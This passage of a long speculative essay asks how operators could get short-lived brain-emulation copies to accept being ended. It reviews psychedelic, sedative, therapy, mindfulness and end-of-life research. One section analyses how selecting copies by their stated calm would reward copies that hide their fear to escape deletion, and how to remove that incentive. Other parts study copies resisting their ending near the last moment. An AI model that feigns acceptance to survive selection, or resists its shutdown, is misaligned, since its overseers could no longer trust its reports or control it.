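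Both research teams suggest that mystical experience explains much of the benefit. Patients who felt a stronger sense of unity, sacredness and escape from time during their sessions generally improved more. The evidence linking mystical experience to attitudes toward death is weaker. At Johns Hopkins, the correlation between mystical experience and gains in death acceptance was 0.38, but it was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for how intense the drug's effects felt. Cohorst and Kajonius found a link between mystical experience and reduced fear of death across studies, but its statistical significance was borderline and it rested on only five results.

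Their review also covers two studies of people who regularly drink ayahuasca, a psychedelic brew from the Amazon. In one, 54 users feared death less than 53 non-users did, and a greater acceptance of impermanence helped explain the difference. This fits Letheby's account, although people who already accept impermanence may be more likely to take up ayahuasca. In the other study, about half of the users had felt themselves die during a session. These users had a stronger sense of transcending death, but did not score lower on death anxiety.

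A simpler possibility is that patients fear death less because they are less depressed and anxious in general. But the New York and Canadian patients became much less anxious without a clear change in their fear of death. General mood may be part of the explanation, but a cheerful template could still produce spurs that fear being ended.

### Which change would help a spur

A spur that believed in life after death might be calm, but it would not hold the forgetting view, because it would expect to survive whether or not its original did. It might still meet the definition of acceptance if its belief was settled and it was willing to stop. However, its calm would depend on a belief that its operators had produced for their own benefit.

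A looser hold on the self would suit a spur better. Parfit reached a similar attitude by argument but expected his doubts to return. A drug might make that attitude easier to feel as well as believe. Patients in these trials were back in an ordinary state of mind long before the researchers measured their attitudes, so their calm did not depend on a drug clouding their thinking.

But a spur that cares less about itself does not necessarily care more about its original. The forgetting view requires a spur to look forward to the original's evening as its own, and a spur with little attachment to any self might be indifferent to that evening too. Researchers could test this now by asking patients about Parfit's Branch-Line Case before and after psilocybin treatment. If the drug made them more willing to regard the replica's life as their own, it would be much more promising for templates than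 the existing questionnaires can show.

The effect on work is also uncertain. After treatment, the Johns Hopkins patients reported more optimism and purpose in life, and their friends, relatives and colleagues rated their attitudes and behaviour more highly. These results are encouraging, but the researchers did not measure job performance. A template might return from its session with new priorities and less interest in work such as bookkeeping.

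### Sedatives

Benzodiazepines, such as lorazepam and midazolam, reduce anxiety by strengthening the effect of GABA, the brain's main inhibitory messenger. Doctors commonly give them to dying patients, but researchers have rarely tested whether they relieve the fear of death. Freitas da Costa, Hartmann and Pagnin (2026), in *Pharmacological Management of Anxiety in End‐of‐Life Care*, found only two suitable studies. In both, patients also received opioids, and the main outcome was breathlessness.

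One of these studies followed 26 dying patients who were anxious and short of breath. After they took lorazepam with morphine or a similar drug, their average breathlessness at rest fell from 6.2 to 4.1 on a ten-point scale within half an hour, and to 1.2 within two hours. The other study involved 101 patients with terminal cancer. After a day, 92 percent of those who received regular doses of both morphine and midazolam reported easier breathing, compared with 69 percent of those who received regular doses of morphine but midazolam only when they needed it.

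A spur would not need this kind of help, because its operators could keep its simulated blood chemistry normal. Its problem would be the dread of death. Freitas da Costa and colleagues write that existential distress often responds less well to ordinary anxiety drugs, but they cite a study of palliative care staff's attitudes, so the claim may reflect clinical impressions more than trials. They also identified a placebo-controlled trial of lorazepam for anxiety in people with advanced illness, but its results were not yet available.

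Even if a sedative removed the dread, it would give the spur no new reason to think that the original's life was its own. The spur would still believe that it was about to die, and would be calmer without having accepted it. At a high enough dose, the spur might not be able to reflect on its ending at all, and a drug that blocks memory, such as midazolam, might make it forget that an ending was coming. At a dose low enough to leave its thinking clear, some of the dread might return.

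Sedatives also reduce a spur's output more than psilocybin does if operators use them throughout its life. Suppose a spur runs for one hour and a sedative slows it by 20 percent. If dread would otherwise have spoiled only the last three minutes, the operators lose 20 percent of the output to save 5 percent. The sedative increases output only if dread would have spoiled more than a fifth of the hour.

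Sedating a spur after it has handed in its work would not reduce its output. But a profit-seeking operator would have little reason to do so, since stopping the spur immediately would be cheaper. A humane operator might sedate a spur that had to wait to be ended, though a spur that knew the plan could start to dread the sedative instead.

Engineers might be able to calm an emulation without the drowsiness that existing drugs can cause. A pill reaches the whole brain, but in an emulation they could strengthen GABA signals in one region and leave the rest alone. They would still have to find the right region, and a spur that was calm but not drowsy might still think it was dying.

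### Trying again from the same starting point

In 1994, Hanson wrote about rerunning crude changes to emulations from identical starting points. His examples were "the equivalent of neuroactive drugs or even torture", though he said he did not advocate such experiments.

Psilocybin's results vary. Among the Johns Hopkins patients who received the high dose in their first session, about a quarter had anxiety that did not fall by half. Some of that variation probably comes from differences between people, and some from how each session happens to go. An experimenter might therefore be tempted to put a thousand copies of one emulated mind through sessions with different doses, music and guides, and keep the copy that came out least afraid. At a thousand times human speed, a six-hour session would take about 22 seconds.

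These experiments could also answer questions that human trials cannot. Researchers could activate the 2A receptors in two identical copies of an emulated mind, one awake and one under a simulated anaesthetic. If only the awake copy lost its fear of death, the effect would depend on the experience and not just the chemistry. Researchers could then check whether that copy's beliefs had also changed.

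But some of the copies would suffer. Staff recorded an episode of anxiety in 26 percent of high-dose sessions at Johns Hopkins. If emulations reacted the same way, about 260 of the thousand copies would have one, and the experimenter would then delete 999 copies, including those the drug had failed to calm. A more careful experimenter could run one session at a time and return to the saved template if it went badly, but that would still end the copy from the bad session, possibly while it was frightened.

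## Training a mind to accept its ending

Psychotherapists also reduce the fear of death, mainly by talking with people about it and having them face things they avoid. Like psilocybin, training could be given to a template before it is copied, and Hanson expects copying to make all kinds of preparation cheaper. But people learn from what they remember, and no emulation would remember being ended.

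### What therapy does to the fear of death

*The effects of psychosocial interventions on death anxiety* (Menzies, Zuccala and colleagues, 2018) combined 15 randomized trials of therapy and of education about death. On average, the programmes lowered death anxiety by 0.45 standard deviations, so a typical participant was then less anxious than about two-thirds of the people in the comparison groups. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which therapists help people question their beliefs and face what frightens them, lowered it by 1.7 standard deviations. The other therapies lowered it by 0.20, which was not statistically significant. *Death anxiety in the time of COVID-19* reports that the best results came from graded exposure, which starts with mildly frightening situations and works up to worse ones.

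An effect of 1.7 would leave the typical patient less afraid than about 95 percent of untreated people. It is well above the 0.97 that Griffiths and colleagues reported for psilocybin, but the true effect is probably smaller than 1.7. Menzies and colleagues judged the trials to be generally of low quality. According to a summary in NEJM Journal Watch, only five of the 15 trials studied clinical groups, and the participants included students and nurses as well as people with cancer or HIV. Some comparison groups received no treatment or were on a waiting list, so attention and the expectation of getting better may explain part of the benefit.

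Later work has not settled which therapy is best. *Effects of different psychosocial interventions on death anxiety in patients* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared ten therapies across 15 trials, 12 of them in Iran. Relative to usual care, CBT lowered death anxiety by 1.94, acceptance and commitment therapy by 3.14, and logotherapy, which helps patients find meaning in their lives, by 4.11. These figures appear to be points on the 15-point questionnaire used in 13 of the trials. The differences between the three therapies could be due to chance. The top-ranked treatment, a form of hospice counselling, supposedly lowered anxiety by 44.88, but that figure comes from a single Nigerian trial of 32 people that used a different questionnaire, so the treatment's ranking means little.

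Each of these therapies might also lead a spur to a different attitude. CBT works by challenging beliefs, so it could teach the forgetting view. Logotherapy might persuade a spur that its hour of work was worth dying for, which is closer to the soldier's acceptance. Acceptance and commitment therapy helps people act on their values while they remain distressed, so a spur trained that way might stop willingly and still be afraid.

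A larger trial, the University of Sydney's *Online Cognitive Behavioural Therapy for Death Anxiety*, will compare an online course with a waiting list in 256 adults who have anxiety-related disorders. Its registry entry lists it as still recruiting. The pilot had no control group, and only 10 of its 20 participants finished the course.

### What a therapist could tell a spur

According to *Existential Approaches and Cognitive Behavior Therapy* (Heidenreich, Noyon and colleagues, 2021), patients in the CBT trials wrote their wills, read obituaries, lay in coffins, watched cremations and pictured their own bodies decaying. Therapists also questioned beliefs such as "my children's lives would be ruined if I died" and "death will be a painful experience".

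A therapist would find it easier to dispute those two beliefs with a spur, because the original's children would still have their parent and the operators could halt the program without pain. But neither fact addresses a spur's fear of ceasing to exist.

Heidenreich and colleagues point out that people who fear ceasing to exist are right to expect it. Someone with a phobia of dogs, by contrast, overestimates the chance of an attack, and exposure works partly because the dogs don't bite. The researchers therefore find it unclear why exposure to coffins or cremations should help with the fear of death, even though the trials suggest that it does.

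Philosophers disagree about whether a spur is mistaken to think its ending is as bad as ordinary death. If Parfit is right, it is mistaken, and a therapist could try to show it why. If Johnston is right, the spur is about to die, and the therapist would be persuading a frightened mind to give up a true belief.

Therapists also have an older argument, which is that death is unavoidable. According to the Australian Psychological Society's *Death anxiety*, people who neither welcome death nor fight it have the least death anxiety. The article quotes the Stoic philosopher Epictetus, who called death necessary and asked where he could go to escape it. A spur, however, could keep running on the same hardware if its operators allowed it. Humans can come to terms with dying partly because nobody can prevent it, but a spur ends because someone has decided that it should. Training a spur to be a Stoic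 would mean training it to treat a business decision as unavoidable.

The timing of the training may also matter. *Reduction of death anxiety in patients with advanced cancer in short-term psychotherapy* concludes that people apparently cannot prepare for existential fears, although therapy helps to counter them. If so, operators would have to treat each spur during its short life, which would take up working time. But the conclusion rests mainly on the finding that few patient characteristics predicted fear, and the study did not try to prepare anyone in advance. It also had no control group.

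### Monks who deny the self

Therapy lasts for weeks, while some Buddhists spend their lives learning that there is no lasting self. In *Death and the Self* (2018), Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues tested Parfit's idea that people who regard their future self as someone else should care less about that self's death. They compared Tibetan monastics with lay Tibetans, lay Bhutanese, Hindus and Westerners. The monastics feared death significantly more than any other group, although the researchers had expected them to fear it least because they denied the continuity of the self especially strongly.

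The researchers also asked people how much of their own life they would give up to extend someone else's. The Psychologist describes the most extreme version, in which participants imagined a pill that would give either them another six months or a stranger another five years. The monastics were the group least willing to give up the extra time.

Belief in an afterlife does not seem to explain the result, since the Buddhists in the study believed in one as strongly as the other groups. Atwood's *Study Suggests Tibetan Buddhist Monastics Have an Above-average Fear of Death* reports the researchers' speculation that the fear may be too instinctive for a philosophical belief to overcome. Marginal Revolution's *Do Tibetan Buddhists fear death the most?* (2018) suggests an economic reading, in which an income effect outweighs a substitution effect. Someone who thinks the future self is a different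 person has less reason to make sacrifices for its survival. But that person may also feel that they have less life, and so hold on more tightly to what is left. A spur with an hour to live might react the same way.

The study shows that people can strongly hold the belief that was supposed to remove the fear of death and still be very afraid. It can't show that the teaching made them more afraid, because nobody assigned the participants to become monastics. People who are especially troubled by death may be more likely to enter a monastery, or monastics may think about death so often that they notice a fear others ignore.

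This suggests a risk in training spurs to give up their sense of self, whether by argument or with psilocybin. A spur that had learned only that there is no lasting self might still fear being ended. It might also care little about its original, much as the monastics preferred six more months of their own lives to five more years of a stranger's.

### Mindfulness and a measure of denial

Studies of mindfulness give more reason for hope. *Effects of Mindful Practices on Terror of Mortality* (Anālayo, Medvedev and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomized trial of brief mindfulness practices that drew on early Buddhist teaching about facing death. *Embracing change*, a study of long-term ayahuasca users, cites the trial as evidence that such training lowers self-reported fear of death. It also cites seven experiments in which more mindful people responded less defensively to reminders of death.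 This second finding is less secure because the usual effect of such reminders has not replicated well in large studies.

Anālayo and colleagues randomly assigned people to practices, so their trial is better evidence about the effect of training than a comparison between monks and other people. But the practices were brief, and a person who reports less fear after one may become afraid again later. As with psilocybin, a return of fear would matter less for a template.

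Both studies relied on what people said about their fear. *Intact neurophysiological markers of death denial in long-term ayahuasca users* describes a task, designed by Dor-Ziderman and colleagues, that measures brain responses instead. Participants look at images of their own face or a stranger's, along with words that are either related to death or merely negative, while sensors around the head record the brain's magnetic fields. The brain normally gives a characteristic response about a quarter of a second after an image that breaks the pattern.

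With negative words, this response appeared for both the participant's face and a stranger's. With death-related words, the researchers could detect it only for the stranger's face. They interpret this as a sign that the brain assumes death happens to other people. People who had used ayahuasca for years showed the same pattern, although long-term users report less fear of death than other people do.

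A person can tailor an answer to a questionnaire, or be wrong about their own feelings, but has little chance to control a response that takes a quarter of a second. However, the task tests whether the brain processes an unexpected image in the usual way when that image links the self with death, which is different from measuring fear. One person might feel calm because they fail to make that link, while another might make it fully and be terrified, as the monastics perhaps were. The missing response could also have other causes, such as distraction from seeing one's own face next to a word about dying.

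The task would be even harder to interpret in a spur. If its brain failed to link its own face with death, the cause could be denial or a sincere belief that the original's life was its own.

### Choosing the best pupil

Shulman proposes training many copies of an emulation by different methods and keeping the best, which can't be done with humans. He mainly has job skills in mind, but he says the same experiments could strengthen the motives that make copies willing to end.

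This method works for bookkeeping because a test of bookkeeping measures the skill itself. Suppose operators give each of 1,000 copies of one mind a different lesson about being ended. Twenty of the lessons make a copy calm, and eighty teach it to talk calmly while it is still afraid. If the operators choose at random among the hundred copies that say they are calm, they have a four in five chance of picking one that is still afraid. If they do, they will give the next round of lessons to copies of a mind that has learned to hide its fear.

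The copies would also have a reason to pretend, because the copy that most convincingly says it doesn't mind deletion escapes it by becoming the next template. A copy that really didn't mind would have no special reason to be convincing.

Operators could remove this incentive by saving each copy's state after its lesson and testing a further copy made from that state. They would end the tested copy whatever the result, and use the saved state as the template if the test went well. A frightened copy could not save itself by pretending to accept its ending. It might still pretend for the sake of the saved state, but a copy that regarded the saved state's future as its own would already hold much of the forgetting view. This arrangement works only if the copies know about it and believe it.

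### Remembering only survival

Suppose an original has made ten spurs on each of 500 working days. All 5,000 spurs have ended, and she remembers none of their endings. She remembers 500 mornings when she agreed to be copied and then found that she was the one who would go home. Each new spur starts with these memories.

This teaches a very misleading lesson. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of another success by adding one to the number of past successes and dividing by the number of trials plus two. After 500 successes in 500 trials, it gives a 501 in 502 chance (99.8 percent) that the next morning will go the same way. But of the eleven minds that will remember agreeing to the next copying, only one will be the original, and the other ten will have an experience they don't remember ever having.

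She may understand all this, but people's expectations also depend on what they have experienced. In the smartphone study of twins, people came to expect the loud noise because they had heard it. The original has never experienced being a spur. After 500 mornings she will probably be very relaxed about making spurs, but she has only learned to be calm about being the one who continues. Operators might still take her calm as a sign that her spurs will be calm too.

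Experience therefore cannot help spurs the way it helps people who repeatedly do something frightening, such as parachuting, because every spur faces its ending for the first time. If a spur finds a way to calm itself ten minutes before it stops, the method is lost unless the spur tells someone.

### Rehearsals that stop short of deletion

The obvious remedy is practice. Operators could tell a copy that it will end in an hour, let it work, and call off the ending at the last moment. They could then save that copy and use it as the template for new spurs, which would remember facing an ending.

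They would also remember that the announced ending didn't happen. After nine such rehearsals, Laplace's rule gives a 10 in 11 chance that the next announcement is another rehearsal. A spur from this template might work cheerfully until the last second because it thinks the operators are bluffing. Its calm would depend on a false belief that it would survive, so it would fail the first condition for success. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects emulations in unusual situations to suspect that they are in a simulation, so spurs might doubt the announcements after only a few rehearsals.

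People treated for phobias also learn that the thing they fear does not happen, but in their case this is true. A fire drill is a closer comparison. It shows office workers where the stairs are, but it can also teach them to assume that the alarm never signals a real fire.

A spur that doesn't believe it will end may behave differently from one that accepts its ending. If it solves a difficult problem shortly before it ends but expects to survive, it has no need to leave the answer for its original. Parfit, by contrast, knew that he would forget and wrote himself a letter. But such a note wouldn't prove acceptance, since a spur might write one out of habit or to appear accepting.

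Buddhists also rehearse death. *Meditation-Induced Near-Death Experiences* describes the nine charnel ground contemplations, which help meditators become less attached to their bodies and understand how bodies decompose. It reports the Dalai Lama's claim that experienced meditators can deliberately induce a state of consciousness that appears briefly at death, so that they can recognize and sustain it when they die. These practices stop short of death too, but they don't teach meditators that the threat of death is false, because meditators know they are practising and have seen other people die.

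### What honest training could look like

The difficulty would remain even if the operators were honest. A copy can remember only the rehearsals it survived, because a real ending leaves no one to remember it.

Suppose the operators are completely open. In each of five rounds they start ten copies from the template, tell them that nine will end, and carry out the plan. The tenth copy becomes the template for the next round. After five rounds, 45 of the 50 copies have ended, but the template remembers surviving all five. Honest training would have to teach it to trust the record over its own memory, much as a person who has driven drunk five times without a crash needs to learn not to rely on that experience.

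Emulations could learn from unusually good records, including the recordings of their lives and the reliable copying histories that Hanson expects them to want. An original could watch the last hours of her earlier spurs, perhaps starting with strangers' copies and working up to her own, as patients in graded exposure work up to harder situations. Operators would have to choose the recordings at random and show them uncut, because showing only the calm endings would mislead her as much as her memory does.

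Spurs could also write to later copies. A spur that spent the last two minutes of its hour describing how it felt would lose about 3 percent of its output. It could describe most of what led up to its ending, though not the final moment, and no later copy could learn this from memory. Hanson expects groups of copies to coach their members through voices in their heads, using statistics about similar copies. If 5,000 earlier spurs had written such letters, a coach could truthfully tell a frightened spur how often the fear had passed and what had helped.

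Operators could still run rehearsals if they told the copies that these were rehearsals. A copy could practise finishing its work, writing its notes and turning its concern toward the original's evening, knowing that nobody would end it that day. The human trials suggest that this might be useful, since the patients who lay in coffins knew that they would get out again. But those patients knew they were going home when they reported their fear, and nobody knows how much of the benefit would remain once a spur knew that its next ending would be real.

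An emulation could also practise by actually losing memories. Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to save an archive copy at least every five subjective minutes. Suppose an original agrees to work from one o'clock to two, after which the operators will restore her from the copy saved at one. At half past one she is like Parfit's pill-taker, knowing that whoever carries on will not remember anything since one, though unlike him she has taken no sedative. Her position is also very close to a spur's, so a frightened original could learn something about how her spurs would feel. But after the restoration she wouldn't remember whether she had been calm or afraid, so she would have to find out from a recording or a letter.

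Operators, unlike the copies, could learn from real endings. They could train two templates by different methods, make spurs from both and watch how the spurs behaved. Suppose 10 percent of spurs are frightened after one method and 5 percent after the other. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, the operators would need about 430 spurs from each template. They would end about 860 spurs, about 65 of them frightened. Comparing a hundred methods would require tens of thousands of endings.

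### Why an original would train herself

Shulman's argument that an emulation should want her copies to care about one another gives her a reason to accept such training. Her copies will have whatever attitudes she has when they are made, so she can prepare them only by changing herself before the copying, while she still counts the spur as part of her own future.

The argument depends on her caring equally about both copies, and her memories may undermine this. If after 500 mornings she expects to be the one who goes home, she may think of the spur as someone who works for her. She would then want it to stop on time, and might not much mind how it felt. Training that made spurs obedient but left them frightened would suit her as well as training that made them calm.

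Equal concern would also change the original. If she cared about the spur as she cared about herself, she would want to read its letter and be troubled if its last ten minutes were terrible. She might give it another twenty minutes to finish a proof, or stop making spurs for a while if too many of them were afraid. An employer who wanted cheap, punctual workers would then have a reason to train only half of what Shulman describes, teaching spurs to care about their originals but not originals to care about their spurs. But a spur starts with its original's attitudes, so an original who had learned to think of spurs as tools would pass that view on to all of them.

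## Whether acceptance lasts through the final moments

A spur could begin its hour calm because of its training, a drug or its template's character, and still panic in the last five minutes. Its original agreed to the arrangement when only a future copy would be ended, and the spur may have confirmed the agreement when it still had an hour left. Laboratory studies of fear give reasons to expect such calm to break down. People close to death seem to lose their calm less often than those studies would suggest, but researchers have rarely observed the last minutes, and the most frightened people may be missing from their data.

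### How fear changes as danger gets close

Researchers who study fear in animals describe defence as a series of stages. *Investigation of human defence responses in a virtual reality environment* explains a version that Fanselow and Lester proposed in 1988. In the first stage, an animal has left its shelter to look for food and might meet a predator, but has not detected one. In the second, it has detected the predator, and in the third, the predator is about to strike. The animal's behaviour depends on how near it judges the attack to be.

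*Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward*, a 2025 review, describes a 2007 experiment in which Mobbs and colleagues looked for a similar change in people. Volunteers moved through a computer maze while a virtual predator chased them, and they could receive painful electric shocks if it caught them. While they stayed ahead, brain regions that help control distress were active, and the volunteers reported little distress. As the predator closed in, activity fell in the prefrontal cortex, which people use to plan and weigh options, and rose in regions linked to fear and panic, including the periaqueductal grey, a small area of the midbrain. In a follow-up study, people made more steering errors when harm was imminent, and the predator caught them as a result. They also reported the most panic at those moments, and their panic ratings closely tracked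 activity in the periaqueductal grey.

*Endogenous opioid system modulates proximal and distal threat signals* reports a similar pattern. When a threat moved toward volunteers in a brain scanner, activity rose in the brainstem and several other regions. No region became more active when the threat moved away. With repetition during the session, fear responses grew weaker in some regions but stronger in the amygdala and brainstem.

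These findings are a problem for a spur whose calm depends on an argument. Parfit's reasoning about replicas takes effort to follow even for a calm mind. If the spur's prefrontal cortex became less active as the ending approached, the spur might no longer be able to follow the argument. *Follow the heart or the head?*, a 2015 review, argues more generally that strong emotion set off by a nearby threat can interfere with thinking and drive decisions.

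An agreement could also fail without any sudden switch in the brain. Suppose a spur's wish to keep its word has a strength of 10 throughout the hour, while its dread equals 60 divided by the number of minutes left. Its dread is 1 at the start, 3 with twenty minutes to go and 10 with six minutes to go. After that, its dread is stronger than its wish to keep its word, and it wants to back out. Suppose another spur's dread also starts at 1 but rises by only one point every ten minutes, reaching 7 at the end. This spur never changes its mind. Operators who questioned both spurs at the start of the hour would hear the same answer. Nobody has measured how dread changes in a healthy person who knows the hour of their death.

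### Whether a clock can act like a predator

A spur nearing its end would see a clock, whereas the volunteers in the maze could see what was chasing them and knew it could hurt them. The ending would be painless, and the spur would lack the bodily alarm that made S.M. and the twins panic when they inhaled carbon dioxide.

But a threat can feel close without being a physical attacker. *Investigation of human defence responses in a virtual reality environment* notes that imminence depends on psychological distance as well as on space, time and probability. In an early study that the 2025 review also covers, volunteers moved a virtual bank away from snake images that threatened to take their points. The amygdala and several other regions were active, even though only points were at stake. A clock might therefore engage some of the same systems. This evidence is limited, though, because the amygdala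 can be active without fear, and the review mentions the periaqueductal grey only in connection with the painful chase.

The same person can also think about death in two very different ways. In *The Hot and Cool of Death Awareness at Work* (2009), Grant and Wade-Benzoni distinguished "death anxiety", a fast emotional state of fear and dread, from "death reflection", in which people deliberately consider what their lives have meant and how others will remember them. They wanted to explain why the attacks of September 11 left some employees too anxious to work and led others to take up careers in teaching, firefighting or health care. A spur that runs for an hour might spend fifty-five minutes in reflection and the last five in anxiety.

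Their distinction is a theory, and they based the half about anxiety on terror management research, some of which has since failed to replicate. One finding they cite is still relevant to spurs. When a reminder of death frightens people, they first tell themselves that they are healthy and that death is far off. A spur with five minutes left could truthfully tell itself that it was healthy, but not that death was far off.

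A frightened spur might still keep its agreement to stop. *Neural defensive circuits underlie helping under threat in humans* reports an experiment in which people decided whether to help someone while facing the threat of electric shocks. Patterns of activity in two brain regions differed between distant and imminent threats, whether or not people chose to help. So a person's brain can register that danger is close while the person still helps. If a spur responded in the same way, its operators would see it stop on time and would have to look more closely to learn that it was terrified.

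### Predicting one's own courage

An original deciding whether to make spurs has to predict how a mind like hers will feel in a situation she has never experienced. Because she predicts this while calm, she may underestimate the fear. Parfit guarded against this mistake when he predicted that he would have doubts with his finger on the teleporter's button. An original who has gone home after 500 copyings has less reason to be cautious.

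Research on how people predict their emotions finds that they tend to overestimate how badly an unpleasant event will affect them. They forget that they will have other things to think about, and they overlook their own ability to find something good in a bad situation. If the same is true of dying, an original might expect her spurs to feel terror that they would not feel.

Goranson et al. (2017), in *Dying Is Unexpectedly Positive*, compared blog posts by people close to death with posts by people who only imagined dying. They found 25 blogs by people with cancer or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement) who kept writing until shortly before they died. They also asked volunteers to imagine having terminal cancer and a few months to live, and to write a post for their own blog. Forty-five volunteers followed the instructions.

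By a word-counting program's tally, negative words made up 1.70 percent of the patients' posts from their last three months and 2.25 percent of the volunteers' posts. The two groups used about the same share of positive words. Over the course of the blogs, the patients used more positive words as death approached, but their use of anxiety words did not change. There was weak evidence that they also used more sad words, but this could have been due to chance.

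### Last statements

The second half of the study is closer to a spur's position because it concerns prisoners who, unlike the patients, were dying by someone else's decision at a time they knew in advance. Goranson et al. collected the official records of the last words of 500 prisoners whom Texas executed between 1982 and 2013. They compared these with 117 statements that volunteers wrote while imagining their own execution the next day, and with 188 poems by prisoners on death row.

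| Text | Negative words | Positive words |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoners' last statements | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Poems by prisoners on death row | 5.1% | 10.3% |
| Volunteers' imagined last statements | 7.0% | 6.4% |

Goranson et al. also asked people to rate the texts without telling them who had written them. Combining both halves of the study and every way of scoring the texts, they estimated that the writing of people about to die was 0.48 standard deviations less negative than that of people who imagined dying, and 0.31 more positive.

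These percentages may exaggerate the difference, because the volunteers' statements averaged 42 words and the prisoners' averaged 110. Multiplying average length by average percentage gives a rough estimate of three negative words in each kind of statement, with many more positive words in the prisoners'. Goranson et al. still found the same pattern when they left out statements of fewer than 25 words. But the three research assistants they trained to rate the texts saw almost no difference in negativity between real and imagined last statements. In a separate test, 151 people read a mixture of both kinds and could not tell them apart.

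A last statement is also public. The prisoner may be speaking to his family or to the family of someone he killed, and he may want to leave them a kind word whatever he feels. The comparison leaves out 104 of the 500 prisoners, about a fifth, who made no statement or said something like "no". Some of them may have been composed and had nothing to add, and others may have been too frightened to speak.

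The patients were a selected group too. Goranson et al. included only blogs with at least ten posts over at least three months, so a person who stopped writing out of despair soon after the diagnosis would not appear. The included patients had begun writing 68 weeks before their deaths on average, and the prisoners had often waited for years. Both groups had time to get used to the idea of dying, but a spur has known that it is the copy for less than an hour.

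Company and religion seem to have helped. The prisoners used more religious words and more words about other people than the volunteers did, which partly accounted for their more positive tone. Goranson et al. suggest that people who imagine dying picture loneliness and a lack of meaning, when they would actually have relatives around them and beliefs to draw on. A spur that spends its last hour working alone might be closer to that imagined death. It may have nobody to say goodbye to, because its family will see the original that evening and has no reason to come. Operators who wanted calm spurs could have them work in groups, or let each spend its last minutes with someone it liked.

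### How much the will to live changes

Chochinov, Tataryn and colleagues (1999), in *Will to live in the terminally ill*, asked 168 cancer patients in palliative care to rate their will to live twice a day by marking a 100-millimetre line. The median change was below 10 millimetres, even over a month. But the largest change per patient averaged 33 millimetres over twelve hours and 68 millimetres over thirty days.

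These two results are compatible, because a patient can be steady on most days and change a great deal on one. According to PsychiatryOnline, patients stayed 22 days on average, or about 43 twelve-hour intervals. If each patient had only one large change, about 2 percent of intervals would contain one. At that rate, a million spurs would have roughly 20,000 large changes, though some would be for the better. The comparison is crude, since illness probably caused much of the patients' change and a spur's life is far shorter than twelve hours. Still, an operator cannot infer from a template's usual mood that every spur will stay calm.

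Tataryn and Chochinov later analyzed the same kind of data, sorting patients by how their will to live changed during their stay. Julião, Antunes and colleagues (2025), in *Total suffering and will to live in persons with life-limiting diseases*, repeated the analysis with 107 patients in Portugal and Spain, who rated themselves once a day for 30 days.

| Will to live during the study | Tataryn and Chochinov | Julião and colleagues |
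|---|---|---|
| Stayed high | 58% | 54% |
| Stayed moderate | 11% | 17% |
| Stayed low | 3% | 4% |
| Fell | 18% | 22% |
| Rose | 10% | 3% |

In both studies, more than half of the patients had about as strong a will to live at the end of the study as at the beginning. This could be good or bad news for operators, because a strong will to live might mean that patients would resist dying, or only that they still enjoyed their days. Neither team asked patients how much they feared the moment of death. Julião and colleagues also stopped collecting ratings from patients whose condition deteriorated, so their data could miss the very end of life.

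For spurs, the causes of changes in the will to live matter more than the size of those changes. Chochinov and colleagues found that depression, anxiety, shortness of breath and a general sense of well-being best predicted the will to live, and that the weight of each changed over time. Relias Media's *Will to Live in the Terminally Ill*, a commentary on the study, reports that physical symptoms replaced psychological ones as the strongest predictors. Julião and colleagues found that patients with worse symptoms had a weaker will to live, with a correlation of 0.57. Operators could spare a spur these physical symptoms.

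A later study by Chochinov points to causes that operators could not remove so easily. PsychiatryOnline's *Psychological Factors Outweigh Physical in Patients' Will to Live* (2005) lists hopelessness, loss of dignity and the feeling of being a burden as the main factors. A spur is not a burden, since its work covers the cost of running it, but it may feel hopeless if it does not see the original's future as its own. It may also feel a loss of dignity if it concludes that its operators will discard it like scrap paper when the work is done.

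### People who ask for an assisted death and do not have one

The best evidence on conduct comes from places where seriously ill people can legally choose an assisted death. These people agree to a planned ending, as a spur does, and are free to change their minds. Health Canada's *Sixth Annual Report on Medical Assistance in Dying in Canada* (2025) covers 22,535 requests resolved in 2024. Of these, 16,499 led to an assisted death, 4,017 ended because the person died of another cause first, 1,327 did not meet the legal criteria and 692 were withdrawn.

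Of the approximately 16,570 people who got as far as the planned time, only 68, or about one in 240, withdrew immediately before it. If the laboratory findings carried over directly to behavior, we would expect many more people to have changed their minds at the last moment.

However, people who doubted their decision had many earlier chances to stop. Another 1,661 people died of their illness without ever choosing a date. Health Canada thinks slow services might explain some of these cases. It also cites research suggesting that approval itself can relieve distress by giving people a sense of control, even if they are unsure about using it. Some of the 1,661 may also have been afraid and kept putting off the decision. A spur on a fixed schedule cannot delay its ending, so it would have to show the same hesitation as fear or refusal.

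About 2,350 people withdrew or never chose a date, and 16,499 went ahead, so fear could have held back at most about one person in eight. The true figure must be lower, since the reasons that doctors and nurse practitioners recorded for withdrawals were mostly about other things. Nearly half of the people who withdrew had accepted some other way to relieve their suffering. More than a quarter decided against an assisted death after learning more about it, and 8 percent had relatives or other important people who did not support it. Fear has no category of its own, though it may be among the reasons in the third of cases marked "other". The figures also do not separate the 68 last-minute withdrawals from the rest, so they do not show why those people turned back.

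Oregon's figures are less conclusive. According to the Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Death with Dignity Act 2025 Data Summary* (2026), 637 people received approval in 2025. By January 2026, 358 of them had had an assisted death and 100 had died of other causes. The authority did not know what had happened to the other 179, so the share who had an assisted death could be between 56 and 84 percent. The summary gives no reasons why the 100 did not have one, though some were probably too ill by then. People can also wait a long time after approval. Of the 400 people who had an assisted death in 2025, 42 had been approved in an earlier year.

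Both sets of figures cover unusual people. Assisted deaths accounted for about 5 percent of deaths in Canada in 2024 and 1 percent in Oregon in 2025, so almost everyone else either did not ask or did not qualify. Those who went ahead had chosen an assisted death, satisfied their assessors and held to the choice while they waited. At best, the Canadian figure of one in 240 suggests how rarely spurs copied from a carefully chosen template might refuse at the end. We can infer little from it about how frightened the other 239 were.

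### How a spur's position differs

The people in these studies were ill, which gave many of them reasons to accept death. In Oregon, 89 percent of those who had an assisted death in 2025 were concerned about losing their autonomy, 89 percent about losing the ability to do things they enjoyed, and 65 percent about losing their dignity. A spur has none of these reasons, and if its operators let it continue, it could expect a good evening. So it would be a mistake to assume that healthy spurs would be at least as willing to die as these patients were.

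Freedom from illness also helps the spur in some ways. It doesn't need to be persuaded that its last hour will be free of pain, and it won't be exhausted or breathless when it has to keep up its resolve. It can think clearly until the end, unless panic prevents it. This clarity may also be a disadvantage, since a dying patient may grow too drowsy to be afraid.

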